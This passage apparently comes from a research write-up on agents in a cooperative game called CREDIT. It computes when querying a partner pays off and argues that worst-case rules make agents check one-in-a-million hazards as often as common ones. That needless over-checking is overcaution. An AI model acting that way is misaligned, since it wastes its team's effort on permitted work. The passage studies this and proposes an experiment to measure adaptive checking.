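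Between these extremes, whether querying is worthwhile depends on how often the partner would choose wrongly without help. With the payoffs above and a partner that also queries, a query gains 0.35 points if the partner would have chosen wrongly and loses 0.225 if not. Querying therefore gains points on average when the partner would be wrong more than 39% of the time. In the balanced game, a partner that takes the highest-valued option is wrong only 25% of the time, so each query loses about 0.08 points on average.

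The game, however, treats an unsafe choice only as a missed reward, while a real accident can do far more harm than the loss of those points. In the earlier database example, 19 readings out of 20 change nothing, but the check is still worth making because its average benefit to the team is greater than the effort it takes. An operator therefore can't identify waste from the share of queries that improve the outcome without also knowing how much harm each prevented accident would have done.

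A rule based on the worst case ignores probability, so it tells an agent to check for a one-in-a-million hazard as readily as for a common one. CREDIT's fixed prompts also give the agents no way to learn from a long run of useless queries. An experimenter could show the agents past results, gradually make the hazard rarer and then more common again, and measure whether they check less often as the risk falls and resume when it returns.
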